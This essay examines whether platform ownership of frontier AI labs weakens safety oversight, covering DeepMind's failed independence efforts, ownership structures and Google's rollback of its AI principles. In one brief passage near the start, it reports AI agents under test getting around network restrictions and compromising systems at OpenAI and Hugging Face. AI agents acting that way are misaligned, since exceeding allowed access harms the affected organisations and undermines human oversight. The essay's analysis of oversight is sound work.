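# Does moving frontier AI researchers into large platform companies weaken or strengthen safety oversight?

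## What is safety oversight, and who owns the frontier AI laboratories?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Two kinds of company build them. Platform companies are large technology corporations that earn most of their money from something else, such as search, advertising, cloud computing or, in one case, rockets, and they run their AI laboratories as internal units. The oldest of these laboratories is Google DeepMind, which began as a London start-up and was bought by Google in 2014. Independent developers, chiefly OpenAI and Anthropic, have frontier models as their main business. Several platform companies own shares in them, but none controls them. Researchers move to platform companies through acquisitions, ordinary hiring and "acquihires", in which a large company hires a start-up's key people without buying the start-up. People who worry about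 dangerous AI disagree on whether such moves make bad decisions harder or easier to stop.

On Friday 17 November 2023, the nonprofit board that governed OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Early on Monday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that he was hiring Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and colleagues to lead a new research team (Robison, 2023, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella hires ousted OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*). More than 500 of OpenAI's 700 employees were also threatening to leave, and Altman would now answer to Nadella "without a non-profit arm telling him what to do", in the words of Big Technology's *Sam Altman To Microsoft*. Altman returned to OpenAI within days and the move never happened, but most of the laboratory's staff had briefly looked ready to leave an organisation whose board had the power to restrain it for a corporation with no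 such board.

### What counts as oversight

Safety oversight is the power of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision, and stop or change it in time. This definition condenses one in *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), which adds that whoever holds the power must also answer for failing to use it. The paper distinguishes technical control, which is whether anyone can monitor or halt an AI system, from institutional control, which is whether somebody is in a position to decide to do so. Oversight needs both, because the ability to halt a system is no use if nobody is allowed to use it.

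Institutional control, on their account, needs four conditions: information, authority, independence and time. Between May and July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI got around network restrictions and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May, but nobody understood its significance until an audit in July, so people with authority lacked the information for about two months. Anthropic's plan for outside evaluators has the opposite gap. The company has promised them the same access as an employee, which should let them see a great deal, but Rosenbacke and colleagues found no laboratory that had described who outside the company can stop anything.

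Independence means that the overseer's pay and position do not depend on the decision going through. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions from the energy company Enron and approved its accounts, and both firms collapsed. The other three conditions depend on time, because even a well-informed, powerful and independent reviewer cannot change a release if the review finishes after it.

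How can an outsider tell real oversight from a description of it? Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that any company asked who can say no should reply with:

- a named person who has defined authority over the decision;
- the date on which the arrangement came, or will come, into force;
- a number that somebody else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge;
- a stop that someone has used, or tested under independent observation, or else an admission that neither has happened.

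A high number of stops does not count as a good score on this test, since frequent stops may mean vigilant reviewers or sloppy work earlier in the process. The test is a proposal, and its creators concede that the theories behind it do not establish that their measures would work. It is still a good way to compare owners, because one can ask the same question of a Google unit and a company with an unusual board.

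Safety research differs from oversight. Researchers who study how models fail produce knowledge that oversight needs, but their work gives them no power over a release. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests the company's methods for keeping models under control, put the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade above ten percent. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which means making far more capable systems do what people intend. He had the information and was free to speak, but neither gave him a veto. Good intentions don't provide oversight either. That same month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the industry must slow down, and the heads of rival laboratories broadly agreed. A company with a sincere chief executive and hundreds of safety researchers can still have nobody with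 the power to overrule the chief executive if he changes his mind.

### Who can overrule whom

In an ordinary corporation, the shareholders elect a board of directors. The board chooses and oversees the chief executive, who hires and manages everyone else. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* starts from this default. A large corporation also has business units, whose heads report to the chief executive, and a laboratory inside a platform company is one of these units. Its head may have great freedom in practice, but the chief executive can replace the head, merge the unit with another, cut its budget or rewrite its safety rules. No outside body has to agree unless the parent company has bound itself by contract.

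A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors must serve a charitable purpose, and a state attorney general, rather than an investor, can take legal action against them if they stray from it. When a nonprofit controls a company, it appoints the company's directors, which is normally the shareholders' most important job. At OpenAI, only the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the board. *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) puts the Foundation's stake in the company at 26 percent, slightly below Microsoft's 27 percent.

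OpenAI's commercial arm is also a public benefit corporation, as is Anthropic. Such a company seeks profit and has shareholders, but its directors have an extra duty. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct and a stated purpose. Anthropic's purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The duty helps directors defend a decision to turn down profit for safety. It rarely compels them to make that decision, because many choices can pass as a balance and, under the Delaware law that governs Anthropic, only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty.

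Super-voting shares carry more votes than ordinary shares, so a founder can control a company while owning a small part of it. Suppose a founder holds a tenth of the shares at ten votes each, and the public holds the rest at one vote each. For every 100 shares, the founder has 100 of the 190 votes, or about 53 percent. That is enough to choose the whole board, though the founder bears only a tenth of any loss when the share price falls. If the founder is also chief executive, the directors supervise the person who chose them. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that 41 percent of companies listing in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10 percent over the previous 45 years.

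### Who controls the main developers

As of December 2026, control is distributed as follows.

| Developer | Form | Who holds the deciding votes | Platform companies' shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Unit of Alphabet, Google's parent | Founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, through super-voting shares | Wholly owned |
| Microsoft AI | Unit of Microsoft | No controlling shareholder; one vote per share | Wholly owned |
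| Meta's AI laboratories | Units of Meta | Founder Mark Zuckerberg, through super-voting shares | Wholly owned |
| Amazon's AI laboratories | Units of Amazon | No majority shareholder; one vote per share | Wholly owned |
| SpaceX's AI division (formerly xAI) | Unit of SpaceX | Founder Elon Musk, through super-voting shares | Wholly owned |
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit | OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the board | Microsoft 27% (October 2025, probably lower since); Amazon about 5% (July 2026) |
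| Anthropic | Listed public benefit corporation | Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven directors; the founders' share decides the other three | Amazon 14.6%, Google 13.4%, neither with votes (November 2026); Microsoft also holds some |

The five platform companies differ in share structure, which matters more here than their exact voting percentages, which change with every sale or gift of stock. Dispersed shareholders could in principle replace the board of Microsoft or Amazon. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls, as a shareholder, the board that oversees him as chief executive, and Musk is in the same position at SpaceX. The argument that a large corporation answers to its shareholders is therefore stronger for Microsoft and Amazon than for Meta and SpaceX.

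OpenAI's ownership percentages change as the company issues shares, and the figures of 26 and 27 percent date from its restructuring in October 2025. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment in February 2026, including $50 billion from Amazon, at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. Issuing that much stock reduces every existing holder's percentage by about 13 percent. If Microsoft bought none of it, its share would fall to roughly 23.5 percent, and further if other investors joined later. Amazon has since paid the full $50 billion for a stake of roughly 5 percent, a Financial Times figure cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. The nonprofit still controls the commercial company despite the dilution, and its equity and rights to further shares were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according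 to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*.

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and hold one special share that elects directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the 2023 design, under which the trustees were to choose one of five directors at first and eventually three. They now choose four of seven, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), which draws on the final prospectus for the November 2026 stock market listing. Shareholders elect the other three, and a single share owned jointly by the seven co-founders carries 50.1 percent of that vote. Public investors divide the remainder, however many shares they buy. The founders' share lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven remain in the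 entity that holds it.

So the trustees have the board majority on paper. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees acting together can overrule the Trust, which would make the trustees' majority a strong default but not final. He also thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees' careers support his view. Lichtenberg lists the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, with a fifth seat vacant. The trustees have authority and, because they own no shares, a fair claim to independence, but they probably depend on people inside the company for information about what a model can do.

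Ownership is only one tie between independent developers and platform companies, and the developers are much less independent commercially than in voting control. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, suspects that the platform companies keep their stakes below control only because control would raise red flags, though that is a guess about motive. The contracts are easier to document. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, and that about 44 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Platform companies can also depend on developers. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought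 Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total revenue. Zinner points out that suppliers' contracts with Anthropic give them rights that their shares do not, and that the existence of those rights does not show that any supplier has used them as pressure.

### The two arguments

The case that platform ownership weakens oversight is based on who has the final say. A unit inside a platform company keeps its safeguards only with the parent's permission, and the executives who can withdraw that permission are also responsible for the products that a delayed model would hold up and the customers that a refused contract would annoy. Even if a laboratory's founders sold on the strength of a promise made in good faith, ten years later the parent's leaders may have changed their minds or left. An independent board has no search engine or cloud business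 to protect, and its legal purpose allows it to dismiss the chief executive over safety alone, even if the decision loses the company money. Researchers who leave a company with such a board for a platform company lose the oversight of the only people who had both a duty to put safety above profit and the legal power to act on it.

One argument that platform ownership strengthens oversight is that the board of a young laboratory may struggle to use its legal power. Such a laboratory depends on its next model and its next round of funding, so a long delay may threaten its survival, and if most of its staff can leave over a weekend, its directors may have little left to govern. A platform company can pay for a delay out of other income. It already has lawyers, security teams and auditors, and it has assets that a court can reach. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026)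 follows the political scientist Mark Bovens in dividing accountability into three requirements: others can observe the conduct, a competent body can demand a justification, and that body can impose consequences. Securities regulators, courts and large customers routinely do all of this to big corporations, at least for part of what those corporations do. A parent company also doesn't have to interfere in how a laboratory is run. When Nadella announced Altman's hiring, he touted Microsoft's experience of fostering founders within the company, naming GitHub, Mojang and LinkedIn, as Robison reported.

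Much of the disagreement is about which of the four conditions is scarcest. Critics of platform ownership worry about authority and independence; its defenders think a rich and experienced owner supplies information and time, and doubt that an independent board's authority survives contact with its investors. What companies have actually done can help to settle this. These observations would count for the view that platform ownership weakens oversight:

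- A parent drops a safety rule or dissolves a review body over the laboratory's objections, and nobody outside the parent can prevent it.
- A promise of independent oversight, made when the parent bought the laboratory, lapses without a public explanation.
- A platform company accepts terms that an independent developer refuses from the same customer.
- An independent board blocks its chief executive on a safety question and the decision holds.

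And these would count for the view that it strengthens oversight:

- A parent's lawyers, security staff or directors delay or change a release that the laboratory wanted to make.
- Disclosure rules force a corporation to reveal a safety problem that a private laboratory could have kept quiet.
- An independent board reverses itself when staff, investors or suppliers threaten to leave.
- An independent developer abandons a commitment because it needs money or fears falling behind, while a platform company keeps a similar one.

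Some evidence will fit neither list. If both kinds of company loosen the same rule within a few months of each other, competition or government pressure is a more likely cause than ownership. Anthropic's listing also makes the two kinds harder to compare, because an independent developer will owe public investors the same kind of disclosure that Alphabet and Microsoft do from November 2026.

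## What became of DeepMind's attempts to keep independent oversight inside Google?

Before selling DeepMind to Google, its founders asked for a body that could overrule Google, and they spent most of the next seven years trying to get one. No other laboratory has spent as long testing whether independent oversight can survive inside a platform company. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. Google paid around $650 million for it in 2014, according to Cai's August 2026 Reuters report, *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role*.

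### What Google promised in 2014

When Google bought DeepMind, it promised to set up an ethics board for the company's technology and reportedly accepted a ban on military use. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in DeepMind, has said that the promised board was a factor in the sale. Facebook had also wanted to buy DeepMind, which gave the founders some bargaining power, and according to Tallinn they used part of it to seek oversight.

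DeepMind and Google signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the acquisition, according to 9to5Google's summary of *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's 2019 article in The Economist's magazine 1843. The contract stopped Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property. It also gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind made, "whenever it may be created". Neither company has published the terms, and much of what outsiders know comes from Hodson's article.

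That was a large concession on paper, since AGI was the company's whole purpose, but the board's control started only once AGI existed. Researchers do not agree on how to recognise AGI, and if the contract defined it, the definition has not been published. The clause did not limit what Google did with less capable systems, which in 2014 meant every system DeepMind had. A board whose main power starts at an unknown date also has little reason to meet before then, and it gets no practice in refusing proposals.

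The secrecy made this worse. The Verge noted in 2021 that the board's scope and membership had always been unclear. An outsider applying Rosenbacke and colleagues' test could not have found a named person or a date. So if Google let the promise lapse, nobody outside the two companies could have noticed.

### One meeting at SpaceX

The board met in August 2015 at the headquarters of SpaceX, whose founder, Elon Musk, was a board member, but it reached no agreement. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk describes this as the group's only meeting and lists Google co-founder Larry Page, Hassabis and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman among those present. Musk's chief of staff at the time told Isaacson that Musk came away thinking Google's leaders had no intention of accepting limits on their power. In 2021 a former DeepMind employee told Business Insider that the ethics board had never convened.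 These accounts conflict, but DeepMind's staff could easily have been unaware of a single inconclusive meeting.

Four months later Musk and others announced OpenAI. The idea predated the failed meeting, though the meeting may have spurred Musk on. Emails that came out in his later lawsuit against OpenAI show Sam Altman suggesting to him in May 2015 that somebody other than Google should get to advanced AI first. Musk was therefore already discussing a rival to DeepMind while he sat on its safety board.

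Musk was independent of Google, but he had his own ambitions in AI. After 2015, this gave Google's executives a defensible reason to refuse to show their plans to outsiders, whatever other reasons they had. Other AI companies face the same problem, because many of the people who understand frontier AI well enough to oversee it have money in it or want to build it.

### Project Mario

In the same month as the SpaceX meeting, Google announced that it would put its businesses under a new parent company, Alphabet. Page would run Alphabet, and Sundar Pichai would become chief executive of Google. DeepMind's founders began to seek a more independent position within the group, an effort code-named Project Mario. Sebastian Mallaby, Hassabis's biographer, described it in an excerpt that the magazine Colossus published in March 2026.

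DeepMind's founders wanted a "3-3-3" board, with three seats each for DeepMind, Google and outsiders. Under a simple majority, a decision would have needed five of the nine votes, so neither side could have overruled the other without the support of at least two outsiders. Google's directors would have needed those two votes to force through a weapons contract, for example, or the handover of a system that DeepMind thought unsafe.

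The board would have protected DeepMind from Google, but it would have given the public much less protection against a risk that both wanted to take, which is likely when they are racing other companies. If the two had agreed, they would have had six votes, and the outside members could only have objected. The trustees who choose four of Anthropic's seven directors have a stronger position on paper, because their appointees can outvote the other three.

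By 2016 the plan had reached a term sheet, a short and usually non-binding document that sets out the main points of a deal before lawyers draft the contract. Pichai refused to let DeepMind go, so the term sheet never became a contract.

His commercial reasons were clear. Pichai was telling shareholders in 2016 that the world was moving from "mobile first" to "AI first", and DeepMind was his most famous AI laboratory. Under a 3-3-3 board, Google would have paid for the research and then had to ask permission to use the results. In 2021, the Wall Street Journal cited people familiar with the talks who said the proposed structure made no financial sense for Alphabet, given how much it had already invested. These reasons don't imply that Pichai was careless about safety. He treated DeepMind the way the chief executive of a platform company normally treats an expensive asset, which is what critics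 of platform ownership expect.

The founders then proposed to turn DeepMind into a "global interest company". The term has no legal meaning, and the legal form they proposed was a company limited by guarantee, a British form common among charities. Such a company has no shares, so nobody can gain control by buying stock. Its members promise to pay a small fixed sum if it fails, and they usually take no profit. They can still appoint and remove directors, so control depends on who the members are.

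According to Business Insider's 2021 investigation, Alphabet would have kept funding DeepMind under this plan and received an exclusive licence to its technology, on condition that Alphabet did not use it for weapons or surveillance. DeepMind would have been legally independent but would have relied on one customer for nearly all of its money. Alphabet could therefore have influenced DeepMind without having a vote, and the outcome of a dispute over the restrictions would have depended on whether DeepMind could survive without Alphabet's funding.

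The founders planned to raise $5 billion from outside investors, including $1 billion from Hoffman, to fund an independent DeepMind. According to its accounts, DeepMind lost £302 million in 2017 and £477 million (roughly $610 million) in 2019, when Alphabet also forgave £1.1 billion of its debt. At the 2019 rate, $5 billion would have lasted about eight years. But losses were growing, and the independent company would have had to buy the computing power that Google had been providing. The plan was serious, but DeepMind would probably have had to return to investors within a few years, under the same financial pressure its defenders hoped to escape.

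Google's ownership of DeepMind weakened the threat to leave more than money did, because Google held the staff's contracts and the intellectual property. The founders could resign, but each researcher would have had to quit separately, and the new company would have started without the code and models that had made DeepMind valuable. The 2014 agreement reportedly stopped Google from taking control of the intellectual property unilaterally, but this veto gave nobody the right to take the property to a new company.

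OpenAI's staff were in a far better position in November 2023, because Microsoft had the computers they needed and already held a licence to OpenAI's technology. DeepMind's founders could have had something similar if the sale contract had returned the staff and code to them whenever Google broke its promises, but no report of the sale mentions such a clause. The founders had the most bargaining power in the weeks before they signed, when they could still sell to another company. They used it to secure a board, but not a penalty for Google if it ignored that board.

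### From the Scottish retreat to the end of the talks

DeepMind's leaders acted for several years as though the separation would happen. Business Insider reported that they told employees about the global interest company at a staff retreat in Scotland in 2017. They drafted an ethical charter that ruled out weapons and surveillance, and listed possible outside overseers, including Barack Obama. In 2019 they registered new British companies to prepare for the split. These steps led staff to expect a separation but did not change who had authority over whom.

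DeepMind did have one working panel of outsiders in this period, on a much smaller scale. In 2016 it appointed independent reviewers for its health unit, which had received the records of about 1.6 million patients from a London hospital trust. The reviewers were unpaid, commissioned their own audits and published two annual reports that included criticisms. In November 2018 Google announced that it would absorb the team behind the unit's main product. The panel closed, and DeepMind said that a structure built for a British unit was unlikely to suit a global one. The reviewers had the information, independence and time to do careful work, but they had no authority over the decision to close the panel.

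Two personnel changes in 2019 also hurt the founders' chances. Suleyman, who had been closely involved in the push for separation, went on leave in the summer and moved to a job at Google at the end of the year. In December, Page stepped down and Pichai, who had refused the plan, became chief executive of Alphabet as well as Google. The founders could no longer try to appeal over Pichai's head to Page, who had bought DeepMind.

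In April 2021 Hassabis told staff that the talks were over. The Wall Street Journal reported this the next month. According to The Verge's summary of that report, an ethics board "staffed mostly by senior Google executives" would oversee DeepMind's future work. This was Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, reportedly the company's highest review board. A DeepMind spokesperson replied that the lab had naturally discussed different structures over the years and that it had operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support.

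Defenders of platform ownership could say that the council improved on earlier attempts. It was actually set up, and its members were executives who could see unreleased projects and enforce a decision to stop one, which is more authority than Musk and Hoffman had at the SpaceX meeting. But the council lacked independence, since most of its members worked for the company whose projects they reviewed. Google has not published the council's decisions, so outsiders cannot check whether it has ever stopped anything that Pichai wanted.

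The 2014 promise had lapsed without a public explanation, which supports the view that platform ownership weakens oversight. It is weaker evidence that anything dangerous followed. Nobody has identified a DeepMind system from those years that a 3-3-3 board would have held back, and Google funded a good deal of slow scientific work that ordinary venture investors might have cut. If DeepMind had stayed independent in 2014, it would by default have had only its investors to oversee it, with no ethics board. The loss is easier to see in military use, the one area where the founders had reportedly insisted on a firm limit. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose, and no independent body within Google had the power to object.

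### The merger of 2023

The next reorganisation gave Hassabis more power but made DeepMind less separate from Google. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 had caught Google off guard, and in April 2023 Pichai merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the company's American AI laboratory. Cai recounts that Hassabis became chief executive of the new unit, Google DeepMind, and that Jeff Dean, who had co-founded Google Brain in 2011, became its chief scientist.

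Before the merger, Hassabis ran a research laboratory that Google's product managers could work around. Afterwards he was in charge of Gemini, the family of models on which Google's chatbot and many of its other products depend. If one person can keep a platform company careful, no one had been better placed to do it. But the merger also meant that DeepMind could no longer leave Google. Brain's people and code had never belonged to DeepMind, and once the two teams were building the same models, nobody could have cleanly separated the part that DeepMind's founders had wanted to take out.

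Hassabis also became responsible for beating competitors, an awkward job for a company's main internal voice of caution. People who worked with him told Reuters that he often put science ahead of making money for Google, and Cai adds that insiders said he had worked against efforts that might have brought in revenue or improved Google's place in the AI race. His allies in the company rejected that description. If it is accurate, it is some evidence that he could resist commercial pressure while he ran the unit. But it is only weak evidence about safety, because putting science ahead of revenue can delay a product without making it safer.

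### August 2026

On 5 August 2026 Google published two notes to staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026). Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the unit's chief technology officer, took over its day-to-day management. He did so as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, without the title of chief executive (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). On the same day Dean and three other senior engineers left to found their own company.

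The new reporting line completed a change that began the year before, when Reuters reported that Pichai was making Kavukcuoglu Alphabet's chief AI architect and moving him from London to California. Kavukcuoglu reported to Pichai in that job but still reported to Hassabis as DeepMind's chief technology officer. Pichai wrote in a memo that the purpose was "more seamless integration, faster iteration, and greater efficiency" in getting models into products. In August 2026 Kavukcuoglu stopped reporting to Hassabis. He now oversees Gemini's development, frontier research, and the Gemini app and developer teams, according to 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026). One executive is therefore responsible for building the models and for much of what Google sells with them, and he reports only to Alphabet's chief executive.

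Google says that power has not moved to California, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). A spokesperson said that the company remained committed to London, that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay there, and that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan the opposite. They thought the rest of Google was partly absorbing the laboratory, because DeepMind had lost a chief executive without getting a new one, and one of them called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". A dozen people familiar with the company also described a shift to California in the press report behind OODA Loop's *Google’s AI shake-up boosts Brin as DeepMind’s Hassabis steps aside*.

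Google's denial is probably true about where people work but less convincing about who makes the decisions. The man who controls Gemini works in Mountain View, where Google has its headquarters, and reports to Google's chief executive. Reuters also reported that staff learned at an all-hands meeting on 6 August that some teams were moving from DeepMind into corporate Google. Reuters described the changes as a further erosion of the laboratory's autonomy, and Google declined to answer its questions about them.

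Who gained influence in the city matters more for oversight than the city itself. Sergey Brin, Google's other co-founder, has come out of retirement to work on AI, and one engineer described him to Nolan as "incredibly hands-on". Unlike Kavukcuoglu or Pichai, he also shares voting control of Alphabet with Page.

It is less clear why Hassabis stepped back. Alphabet gave Reuters no details about the cause. Two people familiar with his thinking told Semafor that he had considered it for at least a year, that nobody forced him out, and that he found little satisfaction in being a technology executive, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 in *谷歌AI人事地震内幕* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, also offers a less friendly reading that begins with a failed image generator in 2024, after which Hassabis demanded and got more control over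 Google's AI. The timing gives some support to the suspicion that he was pushed. Google's flagship model was late, and Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) described the change as part of a series of departures while the company struggled to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic. But no report says that Hassabis and Pichai had quarrelled over safety.

### Does a seat at the table work better?

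Hassabis no longer defends the approach he tried for seven years. "Safety isn't about governance structures", he has said, and he thinks having a trusted role in decisions does more good.

Hassabis has a reasonable case for relying on trusted insiders over formal boards. A formal board meets a few times a year and mostly sees what managers choose to show it. A trusted colleague hears about plans while they are still easy to change and can argue the technical details. Executives are also more likely to take a warning from someone who has helped them succeed than from a stranger with a veto. And the formal structures Hassabis knew best had all disappointed. The 2014 board met once, Google never accepted the 3-3-3 board, and OpenAI's directors used their legal power to dismiss Altman but could not prevent his return.

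He may also have changed his mind because Google refused him the structures and left him only influence. Someone in that position has a strong reason to come to believe that influence was better anyway. He could still be right, but his conclusion carries less weight than it would if he had tried both and chosen. DeepMind's history shows that a parent company can prevent an independent board from being set up. It cannot show that such boards fail, because DeepMind never had a working one.

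The public evidence on Hassabis's influence is thin and mixed. If Constantin's account is right, he won more control after the image generator failed, which shows that Pichai listened to him and gave him authority when he asked for it. His influence over military work is harder to judge. The founders reportedly made a ban on such work a condition of the sale. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons, and Hassabis co-signed the post explaining the new policy. The Pentagon agreement followed fourteen months later.

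Hassabis may have argued against these decisions in private and lost. It is at least as likely that he had come to agree with them and so never used his influence to resist. The second possibility is more worrying for oversight. An arrangement that depends on a trusted person protects others only while that person holds the beliefs he was trusted for, and he may sincerely change his mind. A written rule or an independent board can change too, but somebody has to propose the change, and others can vote against it.

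His new role changes his position on all four conditions for oversight. An Alphabet spokesperson told Reuters that he would work on research and strategy about AGI's effects on society and have few direct reports. According to 9to5Google, he will also work with Pichai on "strategic and global AGI matters" and advise Kavukcuoglu. He has more time, which is partly why he asked for the change. He may be more independent in one respect, because he can recommend delaying a model without having to answer for the missed deadline. But he has lost direct authority over Gemini, and he will probably know less about it over time, because people tend to bring problems to whoever can fix them.

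The change does not refute his view, since he seems to have left the job willingly, he still has access to Pichai, and a clear-headed adviser may do more for safety than an exhausted manager. But it does show how much the arrangement depended on him. When he stopped running Google DeepMind, the authority he had built up since 2023 passed to Kavukcuoglu, whom Pichai had picked for his ability to get models into products. Senior people in Google's cloud business welcomed the appointment for that reason, a source told Reuters. Kavukcuoglu may be just as careful, but no outside director had a say in choosing him. If Hassabis now advises against releasing a model and Pichai releases it anyway, Hassabis can speak out or resign, as any other employee can.

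Dean drew a different conclusion from his years at Google. His new company, Discovery Loop, is a public benefit corporation. Nolan reported that Dean told the New York Times that working outside a public company leaves room for decisions that aren't purely in the company's financial interest, though he was talking about research more than safety. Google became a founding investor and will supply the computing power. It had little reason to worry about Dean's independence, since none of its products depended on a company that had only just opened. By the time DeepMind's founders asked for independence, however, Google already owned the laboratory and was planning its future around AI.

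## What have platform companies done with their own AI ethics rules and review teams?

In Project Mario, DeepMind's founders asked for rules that Google could not change alone. During the same years, Google wrote its own rules and hired people to apply them, and Microsoft and Meta did much the same. Under these rules, reviewers kept an image generator from the public and executives turned down paying customers. But a company can delete its own rules, move its reviewers, dissolve their team or give them a new boss. Whether oversight suffers depends on which of the four conditions a change affects: information, authority, independence or time.

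### Google's list of things it would not build

Thousands of Google employees protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with the company's AI. Google did not renew the contract and drew up its AI Principles in response to the outcry, according to EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), a post by a privacy campaign group. Seven of the principles were aims, such as avoiding unfair bias. Google added a list of AI applications that it would not design or deploy, which appears in full in Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023):

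- technologies likely to cause overall harm, though Google allowed itself to proceed where benefits substantially outweighed risks;
- weapons, and other technologies made mainly to injure people or directly help someone do so;
- surveillance that breaks internationally accepted norms;
- technologies whose purpose conflicts with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

Google's rule against building AI weapons had no exception for large benefits, so a reviewer could cite it to reject a proposed weapon, whatever the contract was worth. The rule still allowed a good deal of military work, and Pichai said at the time that Google would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. Google could also change the rule. It had said that "this list may evolve" and had not promised to consult anyone first.

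In March 2019 Google named eight outsiders to an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which was to meet four times that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender people and immigration. One of the other members withdrew, and Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it.

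Google lost little oversight when the council collapsed. The members were fairly independent, but they could only advise, and four meetings would have given them little time to learn about Google's projects. The collapse is stronger evidence about employee protest, which had won the ban on weapons and a year later helped to end the one outside panel meant to advise on such questions. Protest can stop a company, but it depends on employees being angry, and a dull technical danger may never anger them.

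On 4 February 2025 Google removed the whole list. The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025) reports that the new text promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep Google's work in line with users' goals, social responsibility and international law. The principles still call for respect for human rights. The change mostly affected reviewers' authority. Reviewers previously had to decide whether something was a weapon, which often has a clear answer. They now have to decide whether the oversight is "appropriate", and an executive who wants the contract can nearly always argue that it is.

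Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, wrote *Responsible AI*, the Google post that accompanied the change. They argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together, as Fortune (2025) reported. They also described regular updates to the company's policies as part of being responsible, but did not mention that the bans had gone. Three US senators complained about this omission in a letter to Pichai published by the Office of Senator Markey (2025). They asked whether Google was developing weapons and whether it would consult workers and outside experts before taking on work that conflicted with the 2018 principles.

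Two reasonable arguments support revising the list. The first is that Google wrote it before general-purpose models became its main AI product, and a model that can both draft a letter and help plan an air strike has no "principal purpose". The second is that elected governments should decide about weapons. But Google could have acted on either argument by narrowing the ban, for example to weapons that fire without a human decision, and neither argument explains why its announcement didn't mention the deletion.

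Google's status as a platform company probably doesn't fully explain its 2025 rule change. OpenAI had dropped its general ban on military use more than a year earlier, in January 2024, though it kept a ban on developing weapons. Google's change is better evidence of how easily a parent company can delete a rule than of what an independent developer would have done. When Google signed its 2026 agreement with the Pentagon, any reviewer who objected had no published ban to cite.

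### The researchers who criticised large models

Google also had an Ethical AI team, led by Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, to study the harm its technology could do. In 2020, Gebru, Mitchell and several colleagues wrote a paper on the risks of ever-larger language models, including bias and energy use. Google was already using such models in its search engine. Managers asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees. She set conditions for staying, and Google replied that it accepted her resignation. She says Google fired her.

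Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, said that the paper ignored relevant work and that the team had submitted it for internal review one day before its deadline instead of the required two weeks. In February 2021 Google also dismissed Mitchell, accusing her of moving confidential files out of the company. She had been searching her own messages for evidence that Google had mistreated Gebru.

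Neither woman could block a product, so Google didn't take away any authority over releases. But it made their successors less independent, because they now knew they might lose their jobs over a critical paper. Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had begun a special review of papers on sensitive topics that year, and that it had asked researchers at least three times not to present its technology in a negative light. Dean may have been right about the deadline, but if a company edits its research findings, people who rely on them to learn about risks have less information and can't tell what is missing.

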